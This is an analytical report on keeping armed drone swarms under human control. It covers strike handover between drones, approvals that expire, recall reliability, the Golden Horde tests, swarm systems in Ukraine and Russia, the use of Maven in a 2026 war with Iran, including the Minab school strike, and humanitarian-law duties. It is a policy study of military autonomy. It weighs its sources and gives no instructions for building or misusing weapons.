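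| NATO group, in Boardman and McNeish | Good design, testing, training and limits | Time and ability to influence the system, or limits set in advance | Reporting of mistakes and loss of control | Partly, with strong control before launch and almost none after it |
| US directive | Realistic testing, training and clear procedures | Time limits and a way to switch functions off | Responsibility under existing law | Possibly, if the testing and limits suited the mission |
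| Hepworth and colleagues | A clear intent, limits and an accepted level of risk | Independent action within the intent | Accountability through the chain of command | Doubtful, because the drone couldn't follow an intent to spare civilians |
| Holland Michel | A user fit to decide, who checks for civilians | Active, undistracted human attention | An inquiry into how attentive the user was | No, because nobody was considering the strike when it happened |
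| Just Security | Sound data, a clear interface and limits on the mission | An operator who guides, observes and stops the weapon | Monitoring, and legal review of substantial changes | Depends on whether designers and the commander had planned for people entering the wood |

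## What would keep an armed swarm under human control?

Controlling each robot in an armed swarm isn't enough to control the group. The commander who sent a single drone into the wood at least knew which machine would fire. With a swarm, a commander may not know which robot will strike, how many will be left by then, or what the others will be doing nearby.

### What a swarm adds

Verbruggen points out that a swarm is physically just a set of separate robots. An operator changes a setting or steers a leader, and the group's behaviour follows from how the robots react to one another. Engineers usually find settings that work by trial and error, so they may not be able to explain why a pattern appears or predict when it will change.

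Harm can build up in the same way. Suppose staff estimate that a strike on the road beside a farmhouse has a 2% chance of killing someone inside, and they accept that risk. If five drones each strike a vehicle on that road, the chance that someone inside is killed rises to almost 10%, even though no drone has broken its rules.

The operator may not notice a problem, because radio links can rarely carry constant updates from every robot. Verbruggen adds that a swarm's shape doesn't always show how well it is performing, and that people can't easily see robots reaching agreement. A display might correctly show that 19 of 20 drones are on schedule while the twentieth dives towards a car.

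Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, goes further, arguing that neither supervision nor programming in advance can remove the risk, because any small change has an uncertain effect on the whole swarm. This is convincing for the swarm's movements, but it doesn't hold for every limit a commander may want to set. A drone that knows its own position can obey "never fire outside this area" without help, however the group moves. "No more than four strikes in total" is much harder to guarantee, because the drones have to keep a shared count.

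### A strike that changes hands

At 2:00 p.m. an officer approves a strike on a military lorry driving along an empty road at 50 km/h. The swarm assigns the strike to drone 7. Jamming cuts the officer's link, and enemy fire brings down drone 7. When the other drones stop receiving its messages, they auction off its task, as the search robots did with an unsearched field. Drone 12 wins, and at 2:04 it is ready to fire.

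By then the lorry has travelled about 3.3 km:

50 km/h × 4/60 h = 3.3 km

If the lorry could have turned in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 35 square kilometres. Drone 12 may find the wrong lorry, or it may find the right one outside a school or after the crew has unloaded the ammunition that made it worth striking.

The drones may differ too. If drone 7 had a heat camera and drone 12 doesn't, drone 12 may not be able to detect people beside the road. If drone 12 has a larger warhead, the officer's estimate of the harm no longer applies, even if the lorry hasn't moved. If drone 7 has only lost its radio, both drones may strike, the second perhaps as people arrive to help the wounded.

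US policy doesn't clearly rule this out. The Pentagon's directive limits semi-autonomous weapons to targets that an operator has selected, and a Department of Defense text from before the 2023 revision applied the same limit to such weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lose contact. Neither rule limits how long ago the selection was made, so Drone 12 would seem to comply if it struck the lorry the officer selected.

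### The ICRC-SIPRI framework

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, sets out practical ways to deal with such changes. Users can't know exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, so they need to be reasonably certain of its effects in the setting where they use it, and to have real influence over how it functions in the particular attack.

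Measures for keeping an armed swarm under human control can be grouped into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment, and human-machine interaction, which includes supervision and the ability to intervene. Most attacks will need all three. If jamming is likely to prevent supervision, users have to limit the weapon or its environment more tightly.

Boulanin and colleagues consider that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because anything in the area that fits its target profile is then in danger. On this view, the handover to drone 12 is part of the attack the officer approved, and the officer's precautions have to cover it. On a rival interpretation, an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target, so drone 12 might be starting a new attack that no person has judged.

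Supervision alone would take a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to oversee robots safely, which allows one for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. For 20 drones with one payload each, that comes to 41:

20 + 20 + 1 = 41

No army would want a swarm on those terms, but the formula is a reminder that watching the targets, watching the surroundings and watching the machines are separate jobs, and that one operator may not be able to do all three.

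### Limits on targets, area, time and number

A narrow target profile reduces the risk of striking the wrong kind of object. It works best for things that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles. A lorry or a bridge may be a lawful target only because of how someone is using it, and a profile based on shape or heat can't establish that. In a mixed swarm, engineers also need to write and test a profile for each kind of sensor. A list of protected buildings can help, but it is only as accurate as the map it relies on, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

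An area limit keeps the search away from places that nobody has checked. If the officer had approved a strike only on a 2 km stretch of empty road, the lorry would have left it within 2.4 minutes and drone 12 could no longer have attacked it. The limit fails if jamming makes a drone misjudge its position, or if civilians enter the area. Losing drones also weakens it. If 20 drones can check every part of an area every two minutes, ten survivors will need about four, so their information about who is there will be older.

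A time limit reduces the chance that people will arrive or soldiers will surrender while the weapon is active. Each drone can enforce the limit with its own clock, even when jammed. But the limit doesn't protect a bus that arrives in the first minute, and a mission that requires hours of searching will need tighter limits of other kinds.

Limiting the number of strikes a swarm can make restricts the damage from an error that every drone shares, such as a bad target profile. But if a swarm with a limit of four strikes splits into two groups that can't communicate, each group may make four, for a total of eight. Before launch, planners could prevent this by giving four specific drones permission for one strike each. The total could then never exceed four, but the swarm would lose some of the resilience that makes swarms attractive, because no other drone could take over if one of those four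 were lost.

### Keeping civilians away

Limits on the swarm's environment are meant to keep conditions there from changing. At sea or in the air, forces can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land, they can use barriers and warning signs, or choose places where nobody lives.

Boulanin and colleagues note that forces fenced and marked minefields for the same reason, but this did too little to protect civilians, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. A swarm can be harder to fence off than a minefield because the dangerous area may move with the robots. Warning residents also warns the enemy, and people who have to fetch food or reach a hospital may enter the area anyway.

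### Approvals that expire

An officer's approval for a strike could expire after a set time, so that a drone can't act on an old decision. The time limit should run from the last good sighting of the target, not from when the officer approves the strike. If the officer relied on an image that was already three minutes old, a two-minute limit starting at approval would allow a strike based on information up to five minutes old.

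No single time limit on strike approvals suits every target. A lorry at 50 km/h covers 100 m in about seven seconds, so an estimate of who is within 100 m of it is outdated within seconds. Approval to strike a launcher parked in an empty field could reasonably last longer.

It would be better if the approval included the conditions that made the strike acceptable, and if those conditions passed to the next drone with the task. The officer might allow a strike only on this lorry, on this stretch of road, before 2:02 p.m., by a drone with a heat camera and a warhead below a certain size. Software can check the time, place and equipment fairly easily. Checking that nobody is nearby requires it to recognise people, and checking that the lorry is still carrying ammunition may be impossible from the air.

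An enemy could also exploit the expiry time. If approvals last two minutes, two minutes of jamming may be enough to save the lorry.

### Lost contact and recall

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when its link fails. It could carry on with the approved task, hold fire and wait, fly home, or destroy itself somewhere safe. Carrying on preserves the attack but leads to drone 12's problem. Flying home is safer for people near the target, but the drone could crash on the way and leave its explosive in a field. Verbruggen warns that unexploded weapons from a swarm could kill civilians after the battle.

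A recall command addresses new information, such as a report that the lorry is now carrying prisoners. Suppose each of 20 drones has a 95% chance of receiving it, independently of the rest. The chance that all 20 receive it is only 36%:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Drones can improve those odds by repeating the command to their neighbours, but this doesn't help a drone that has lost contact with the whole group. Delay is another limit, since a recall sent 8 seconds before impact will arrive too late if the link has a 10-second delay. Boulanin and colleagues say the delay can range from milliseconds to minutes.

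Requiring each drone to hold fire unless it has received permission within, say, the past 30 seconds is more reliable than letting it attack until told to stop. If the link fails, the attack stops, which protects people near the target. But the enemy can also stop the attack with a jammer, which may defeat the purpose of a swarm meant to keep working under jamming.

### Golden Horde and testing the whole swarm

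The US Air Force's Golden Horde tests show that networked weapons can identify the right targets and still hit something else. On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two guided bombs that exchanged messages as they fell. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, the bombs detected a GPS jammer, but their software ranked it below other targets under rules a mission planner had loaded. The bombs then identified the two highest-priority targets. An improper software load kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system, so the bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

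The laboratory's commander, Brigadier General Heather Pringle, said the bombs kept to their original course because the flight software couldn't accept updates from the processor that handled their cooperation (Defense News, *US Air Force’s ‘Golden Horde’ swarming munitions program to get second chance*, 2021). The test met nine of its 13 objectives.

By the Air Force's account, the bombs chose their targets according to the rules, but a fault between choosing the targets and steering to them led the bombs to hit the wrong one. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, correctly writes that the mission failed because the bombs hit the wrong target, but this could suggest that the swarm chose badly. The cooperation software could have passed a test on its own. An operator whose display showed only the targets the bombs had agreed on would have expected them to hit two other places.

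The fail-safe gave the bombs a place to land. A falling bomb can't turn back, so planners have to choose that place before launch and make sure it stays empty.

The engineers corrected the fault and checked the new software in simulation. In February 2021, four bombs divided up several targets and struck them at coordinated times, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In May, two F-16s released six bombs, according to AFRL (2021). A ground station also sent those bombs a new high-priority target in flight, as Space War's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* reports. So people outside the swarm could redirect it while the link worked. The test's three objectives did not include cancelling an attack.

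Two bombs form only one pair that might exchange messages, but six form 15 pairs and 20 drones form 190. Verbruggen explains that checking each robot against its specification does not verify the group, partly because messages are not synchronized and robots often have some randomness built in.

Losses multiply what needs testing. A swarm that starts with ten scouts, six armed drones and four radio relays can end up with 385 different combinations of survivors, counting the full swarm and the case where none are left:

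11 × 7 × 5 = 385

Even for one combination, 100 test missions without a wrongful strike would show only that the true rate is probably below about 3% per mission in similar conditions. Simulation can add thousands of runs cheaply, and the Golden Horde programme moved towards it after its flights. But Verbruggen notes that simulations and laboratories often leave out the noise and weather that make real swarms unpredictable.

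Commanders could limit the swarm to combinations of drones that engineers have tested. For example, it might stop attacking if fewer than two drones with heat cameras remain. But the enemy could then stop the attack by shooting down those drones, and a drone cut off from the group might not have an accurate count of how many were left.

Logs help people find faults after a strike, which may prevent another but can't save the people already hit. For the strike on the lorry, investigators would need to know what drone 12 had received and when, and what its camera showed, not just that an officer had approved the target at 2:00 p.m. The explosion would probably destroy drone 12's own log, so the drone would have to send a copy first, which jamming could prevent. Longo warns that audit trails can demonstrate control on paper without supporting anyone's judgement.

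### Stopping missiles and searching a town

The same limits work much better against incoming drones or missiles than in a search for people or vehicles in a town.

| Limit | Defence against drones or missiles | Search in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Speed, height and course rule out most other objects, but not every friendly aircraft | Soldiers and civilians may use the same vehicles, and a soldier may surrender |
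| Area | A zone around a ship or base, with warnings to other traffic | Streets where people live |
| Duration | Seconds or minutes during an attack | Possibly hours |
| Approval | One approval may cover a whole salvo | Each target needs a fresh look just before the strike |
| Lost contact | Continuing briefly inside the zone may be safest | Holding fire is usually safest |

If 40 drones approach a base at 180 km/h and its radar detects them 5 km away, they will arrive in 100 seconds. A person who needs five seconds to judge each drone can assess only 20 in that time. The person can then sensibly use their judgement to approve the defence against the whole group, because everything that fits the profile is probably attacking.

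In a town with 2,000 vehicles, five of them military, a classifier as accurate as the one in the earlier launcher example would flag about 100 civilian vehicles and four or five military ones. If an operator gave a single approval to strike everything the classifier flagged, the strikes would mostly kill civilians.

The older Department of Defense text similarly allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks, but not to select people as targets. Boulanin and colleagues likewise conclude that weapons used against people are likely to need close human involvement in all circumstances, because a person can surrender or be wounded at any moment. They think some weapons used against objects might not need supervision in narrow conditions.

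Defensive weapons can still cause unintended harm. In 2003, Patriot crews defending against missiles shot down friendly aircraft, and an interceptor that chases a drone over a neighbourhood may drop wreckage there. Limiting where interceptors can fly would reduce the risk from wreckage but let some drones escape.

### Is control before launch enough?

A contributor to War on the Rocks argues that people exercise the judgement that matters when they authorise force, before launch. American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, so a rule that required a working communications link could leave them without usable weapons. Hälterlein writes that some states similarly hold that a person can use such weapons responsibly by defining the types of target in advance.

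There are good reasons for this view. Planners may have hours to consult lawyers and study a place, while an operator watching a poor video feed may have ten seconds to decide. People have also long used weapons they couldn't call back, as Horowitz and Scharre noted with the example of a thrown rock. Some participants in the ICRC-SIPRI workshop also expected better technology to reduce how much control users need during an attack.

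Verbruggen replies that it is a mistake to judge swarms by the standards for munitions, because a swarm can do far more after launch and its members respond to one another. Verbruggen argues that "some type of control after launch is necessary." Drone 12, for example, took over its task four minutes after the approval and had to find the target again.

The law also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Boulanin and colleagues infer that users need to supervise the weapon in all but the most static and predictable settings, and that earlier planning can't replace control at the point of use. Defenders of launch control could answer that nothing can become apparent to someone who has no link to the weapon, but this defence is weak if the commander chose the weapon knowing that the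 link would probably fail and that civilians were likely to arrive.

Boulanin and colleagues raise another objection that better planning can't answer. A person watching the target can decide not to kill even when the law would allow it, for instance out of mercy, but a commander who approved the strike an hour earlier no longer can.

Leaving mercy aside, the two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Both could accept launch control for a brief defence over open sea, where the facts are unlikely to change before the weapon acts. They could also accept it for a moving target if the approval expired as soon as the facts behind it might have changed. Under such an approval, drone 12 would not have attacked the lorry. The swarm would need no link to stay within what a person had judged, but it would miss more targets, and armies that want swarms for fighting under jamming may not accept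 that.

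## How much human control is there in systems now in use?

Most AI-guided drones in combat today decide much less than drone 12 did when it took over an approved strike. A person usually picks the target, and software handles the last part of the flight. Some systems automate more, but for several of them there is too little public evidence to establish whether a person chose the target.

### Homing on a target and choosing one

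Many attack drones have terminal guidance, which homes them in on a target a person has chosen. Suppose a pilot sees a lorry on a drone's video and marks it from 500 m away. Jamming then cuts the link, and the software steers to keep the lorry in the centre of the picture. At 100 km/h, the drone arrives 18 seconds later, so the pilot's judgement is still recent. The software might lose the lorry behind a tree and lock onto another one, but it doesn't decide what is worth striking.

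When the machine does the selecting from a target profile, it may strike a lorry that no person has ever looked at.

A person can also choose the target and let software decide which drone attacks it and when. On video, this looks much as if the software chose the target, because several drones dive without further orders. News reports tend to call all of these drones autonomous, so it is worth checking who picked the target in each case.

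Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases in June 2025 was closer to terminal guidance, because pilots flew the drones as long as they had a signal. In *Drone Swarms*, a Ukrainian analysis, Veselov (2026) credits the raid's success to 18 months of preparation, including choosing targets, not to collective intelligence among the drones.

### Ukraine's small swarms

The best-documented combat swarm is Swarmer's, which has one scout drone and two bombers. To Vima's *AI powered drone swarms have now entered the battlefield*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes a typical attack on a Russian trench. The operator gives the drones a zone to search and orders the attack once they have spotted a position. The scout maps a route for the bombers, and the drones then decide which of them will release the bombs and when.

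Accounts differ on who finds the target. In The Straits Times, the operator finds it using the scout, while in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), the scout identifies it. In both accounts the operator has a chance to refuse, but the value of that chance depends on what the operator sees. An operator watching the scout's video might notice soldiers surrendering, but one who gets only a "position found" message could not. Each bomber can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench, so a single order to two bombers could release 50.

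A senior Ukrainian officer told the Journal that his unit had used the software more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that other units had used up to eight. Each mission takes three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) instead of nine, but with three drones that is still one person per drone. He also said that the drones at first exchanged so much data that they overloaded their network. His account is useful because he doesn't work for the maker, although he gave no figures for hits or mistakes.

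Swarmer (2026) says its software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The company doesn't call them all swarm attacks, and they can hardly all have been. Roughly 400 units would have had to use the software as often as the officer's unit did to reach that total by August 2026. Many of the missions were probably flights by single drones. razomua.media's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq* reports that the company had revenue of $310,000 and a loss of $8.5 million in 2025. That revenue is small for software in wide military use, though Ukrainian units may have paid very little for it.

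The Pasika system from Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, leaves more to the operator. Small attack drones navigate to an area on their own and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they receive an order to strike targets the operator has identified. A National Guard operator told The Straits Times that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have been too fast for drones flown one at a time.

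The American firm Auterion has gone further with handovers. With its Nemyx software, the operator selects a target and the drones do the rest. According to Auterion's chief executive, if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target, as drone 12 did. The Straits Times reports that this capability may already be in use in Ukraine. Auterion describes the handover but not whether the operator's approval expires, which would matter a great deal.

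The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, wants drones to carry out whole missions with minimal supervision. It lists autonomous bombing and the detection and identification of targets among its next challenges. These plans aren't evidence that its drones already choose targets in combat.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is driving these developments. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group assigned a single operator to a raid by five bombers to save manpower. The Ukrainian outlet Texty, in *Ціла група дронів одночасно* (2026), describes soldiers using group control to carry supplies to the front, which helped them double their deliveries in a month. Supply flights are a good place to start using group control, because a drone that goes astray loses a load of food or ammunition but doesn't attack anyone.

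### How many attacks are autonomous?

Ukraine's official strike totals don't show how much control humans have over its drone attacks. The Defence Ministry counted more than 1 million verified targets struck by drone units between January and mid-July 2026 (Hodunova, 2026, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*). The monthly number rose from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June. But the ministry doesn't separate autonomous attacks from piloted ones, and it counts hits without giving the number of attempts. These figures are therefore not enough to calculate a success rate for autonomous attacks, or to tell how much of the increase came from software and how much from having more drones.

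Large attacks are also weak evidence of swarming. On 13 March, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front, and The Straits Times suggested that swarms may have played a role, but several hundred pilots coordinating their flights could have produced the same effect.

Robert Tollast, a researcher at RUSI and a more independent source, wrote in July 2026 that armed forces had demonstrated swarms to some extent in live-fire trials, but that nobody had used them on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. He prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" for what exists now. His assessment is compatible with the officer's account, because a hundred missions are routine for that one unit but very few compared with 200,000 hits a month.

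### Russia and Israel

Russia's V2U drones follow one another by camera, so jamming wouldn't stop one from attacking a target that the drone ahead has missed. The Straits Times explains the order of attack but not who ranks the targets, or whether anyone approves a strike once the drones are in the air. A planner may choose each target before launch, leaving the drones only to cover one another's misses. But if the drones find their own targets, they may hit one that no person has assessed.

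Russia also makes much larger claims. TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* summarises an article from the Russian Defence Ministry's journal. According to that article, groups of 20 to 30 Geran-2 drones (the Russian version of the Shahed) divided the roles of scout, decoy and striker, and overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400% in February 2026. The summary doesn't explain how the percentage was measured. Overload is also poor evidence of coordination, because a salvo of drones on fixed routes can overwhelm a battery just as well. Veselov finds no public evidence of Shaheds redistributing targets after losses, though some decoys may relay communications, which would be a step towards redistribution.

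The evidence that Russia is adding AI to single drones is stronger. The analyst Rob Lee told the BBC that Russian forces were using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (December 2026). Lee added that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. In a city, many of those errors could involve civilian vehicles or homes. His remarks don't establish whether the drones choose targets in these cities or only recognise those a planner assigned.

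Israeli officials told local media in 2021 that the military had used a swarm of small drones in Gaza to locate, identify and attack militants. If the drones did all three without human involvement, this would be the clearest case on record of machines selecting targets. But the officials may have meant that people did these things using the swarm, and it is also unclear how the drones communicated. The Israeli military doesn't appear to have discussed swarming since, and it declined to comment to the Journal. Some experts take its silence as a sign of technical trouble, though militaries also keep quiet about systems that work.

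### Tests and purchases in 2026

A Swedish test in September went furthest in letting the machine choose its target. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone bombed its target successfully but relied on a map a person had drawn. If the map marked where the drone was allowed to attack, a person limited the area and the machine selected the target within it. That would make the drone an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions. One successful strike is very little evidence of reliability, since a drone that chose wrongly half the time would have an even chance of passing.

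*How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes soldiers testing drone swarms, autonomous trucks, mine detectors and robotic charges for clearing a path through obstacles at Project Sandhills 2.0, a US Army exercise held at Fort Bragg in August. Using a robot to blow a gap in a minefield spares engineers from doing it under fire, and it raises fewer questions about selecting human targets. The exercise also included an anti-drone turret that needed a person's authorisation to use its weapon. In July the Army had picked four companies to build prototype breaching systems, and it plans to assess the unit that will use them in early 2027.

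Lockheed Martin tested a defensive drone swarm called CARI in September. According to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, the drones form a three-dimensional barrier against an attacking swarm and adjust it as the attackers change course. The company reports that the formation kept working when some drones temporarily lost their connection. This is useful evidence of resilience, though it comes only from the maker. It doesn't show what the swarm would do if all its drones lost contact with their operator, or who decides that an approaching drone is hostile.

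JURIST cites the Marine Corps' Bullfrog, a gun that aims at drones automatically, as fielded hardware that can select and engage targets without a person. But automatic aiming doesn't show that the gun can fire without a person. If a marine has to pull the trigger on each drone, the gun is semi-autonomous. The Corps also selected the gun only in July 2026, and its selection doesn't show that units were already using it.

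### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The largest known use of AI in targeting involves Maven, a decision-support system rather than a swarm. As with Lavender, people approve what it recommends. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that US forces reportedly used Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets in Iran and help select the munitions. Senior officials have credited AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale.

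A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in an article carried by NDTV, that the department's AI tools "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This can be true even if the software has a large influence on targeting, since an officer who approves every strike may be working down a list that the software ranked.

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reports that preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, and that Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of the strikes beforehand, so this figure doesn't show how long anyone had to decide.

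### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles struck the school in Minab on the first day of that war, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that an accumulation of smaller failures caused the strike. Somebody entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, under an outdated label as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and it was among those recommended for the first day. It isn't clear how much of that recommendation came from software.

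The building was wrongly labelled as a base in old intelligence records, and any targeting system that used those records, even a paper one, could have sent a missile to the same place. No published finding indicates that an AI model examined the building and mistook it for a base.

The officials do blame the way people relied on AI. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to catch stale data took the lack of a warning as reassurance, which is a form of automation bias. Palantir, which denies that its software was at fault, has since added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. An automatic check was therefore possible, but it might not have flagged the school.

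Other causes had nothing to do with AI. The order for an overwhelming attack left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Planners chose not to involve that team, and nobody on it reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

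Both sets of causes help explain the speed of the strikes. Without software that could prepare a list in minutes, the military might have struck fewer targets on the first day or started planning earlier, but commanders chose the pace. Human Rights Watch argues that an army shouldn't be able to use time pressure created by its own choice of AI tools as an excuse for skipping precautions.

In September 2026, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). These included the attack on the school, which the investigators described as clearly identifiable. They reached their conclusion without needing to settle the role of AI. The Los Angeles Times quotes their view that the failure to verify the target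 "went beyond negligence".

The Pentagon began its own investigation in March but has not published the findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report of delays to a related intelligence review. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that by October the main report had been nearly complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike had still not been named. The claim that staff relied too heavily on Maven therefore still rests on unnamed officials,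 though they were in a good position to know.

### The systems side by side

"Not reported" means that the accounts discussed here don't cover that point. Many of these gaps concern what happens when a system loses contact with its operator, even though jamming, which can cut that contact, is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

| System | Who finds the target | Who selects it | Who approves the strike | After contact is lost | Evidence |
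|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Usually the pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Drone homes on the marked target | Good on how it works; no error rates |
| Swarmer (Ukraine) | Operator or scout drone; accounts differ | Operator, by ordering the attack | Operator | Not reported | Fair: maker and an unnamed user; no hit rate |
| Pasika (Ukraine) | Operator | Operator | Operator | Not reported | Limited: maker and one user |
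| Nemyx (US; possibly used in Ukraine) | Not reported | Operator | Operator, by selecting the target | Another drone takes over a lost drone's target; loss of the operator's link not reported | Limited: maker and a Pentagon video |
| The Fourth Law (Ukraine) | Drones, as a goal | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Weak: company's plans |
| V2U (Russia) | Not reported | Not reported, but drones attack in a set order | Not reported | Drones follow one another by camera | Weak on human control |
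| Israeli swarm, 2021 | Swarm, by officials' account | Unclear | Not reported | Not reported | Weak: officials' statements to local media |
| Swedish test drone | Drone | Drone, with a human-drawn map | Not reported | Not reported | Limited: one reported strike |
| Fort Bragg turret | Not reported | Not reported | A person | Not reported | Limited: Army's description |
| CARI (Lockheed Martin) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Formation held when some drones lost connection | Weak: maker's account |
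| Bullfrog (US Marines) | Gun | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Limited: one legal commentary |
| Maven in the Iran war | Analysts and software | Staff, with software recommendations | Commanders | Doesn't apply, because Maven fires nothing itself | Good on its use; unnamed officials on its effects |

### The forecast of 2019

In 2019, Verbruggen predicted that operational swarms were a few decades away. The first known combat use of Swarmer's software came around the autumn of 2024, when Ukrainian forces used it initially to lay mines. UNIDIR's definition counts three drones that coordinate an attack as a swarm, so by that definition the forecast was badly wrong.

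If a swarm means hundreds of drones that react to events together, coordinating eight drones in combat, or 25 in a test, is still far from one. Tollast told the Journal that the Ukrainian attacks fell short of what many would consider a full swarm, and Veselov thinks neither side has yet combined real coordination with mass.

Still, it would be unwise to count on having decades left. Tollast cites a 2007 study that predicted one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, and he says 100 is possible today. Swarmer was preparing a test with more than 100 drones when the Journal visited. The Ukrainian analysts who expect mature swarms of tens of drones in two or three years think the main obstacle is building radio networks that let larger groups share data. Better radios would let an operator direct many more drones with one order, but they wouldn't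 give the operator any more time to look at each target.

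## What do law, policy and treaty talks require?

International humanitarian law places duties on the people who plan and launch an attack, and largely leaves them to work out how much they can hand over to a machine. No treaty sets how long an operator must look at a target, or requires anyone to look at it just before a strike. The United States has added its own policy on autonomous weapons. Many states want a treaty on these weapons, and in November 2026 they got two more years of talks, which may or may not produce one.

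### What the law asks of an attacker

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. Suppose an officer wants to send a swarm against five lorries that carry shells to an artillery battery. The rule of distinction allows the officer to attack the lorries but not the civilian vans on the same road. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The officer must also take feasible precautions, including verifying that the lorries supply the battery and calling off the attack if it turns out that they don't.

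These duties fall on people. A chair of the CCW's expert group said in a summary that one possible basis for consensus was that the law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines" (Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*). If the drones can't tell a lorry from a van, the officer has to make up for it, perhaps by choosing a stretch of road without vans, or use a different weapon.

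Lawyers should have reviewed the swarm long before this. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, requires legal reviews of new weapons, as SIPRI notes. Reviewers ask whether armed forces could use the weapon lawfully in the intended conditions. They can't know who will be on a particular road next year, so a favourable review doesn't make any particular attack lawful. It is also hard to say when the review of a software-driven weapon is finished. An update to the image classifier could change which vehicles the drones attack without any change to the hardware, and states have not agreed on which changes should trigger a new review.

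The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. In September 2026 Hegseth told the department to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days is probably enough to review a familiar gun on a new mount, but it seems short for software that selects targets.

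None of these rules specifies how much human control is required. They set out what attackers must establish, but not how recently a person must have established it or how much of the work software may do. The 1980 CCW has protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, but none on autonomous weapons. Two lawyers could therefore agree on every existing rule and still disagree about whether a drone that searches a wood for two hours without contact is under enough human control.

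### Several strikes under one approval

Proportionality gets harder when one approval covers several strikes. Suppose the five lorries are parked along a village street, and staff estimate that each strike would kill 0.4 civilians on average. All five strikes would then kill two:

5 × 0.4 = 2

Suppose also that the battery needs at least three lorries to keep firing, so destroying three of the five silences it.

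If the swarm's software checks each strike separately against a ceiling of, say, one expected death, every strike passes, because each carries only 0.4 expected deaths. Twenty such strikes would also pass, despite a total of eight expected deaths. Checking only the total can miss strikes that add deaths for little advantage. Two expected deaths may not be excessive for silencing a battery that is shelling a town, but the first three strikes achieve that with 1.2 expected deaths, and the last two add 0.8 deaths and very little advantage.

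Several NATO countries declared when they joined the protocol that they weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole, not part by part. That makes sense for a swarm, since no single lorry matters much. But it would be a weak justification for the fourth and fifth strikes if the drones could have stopped after three. The officer could approve three hits and allow further strikes only to replace misses. The drones would then have to recognise a hit and keep the shared count that any limit on the number of strikes requires.

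The estimate can also become outdated during the attack. If the first explosion brings neighbours into the street, and each later strike would now kill one person on average, the expected total more than doubles:

0.4 + 4 × 1 = 4.4

Nobody approved an attack that would cause that much harm. An officer watching the street could stop the attack after the first strike, but one without a communications link would have had to consider the risk to neighbours before launch.

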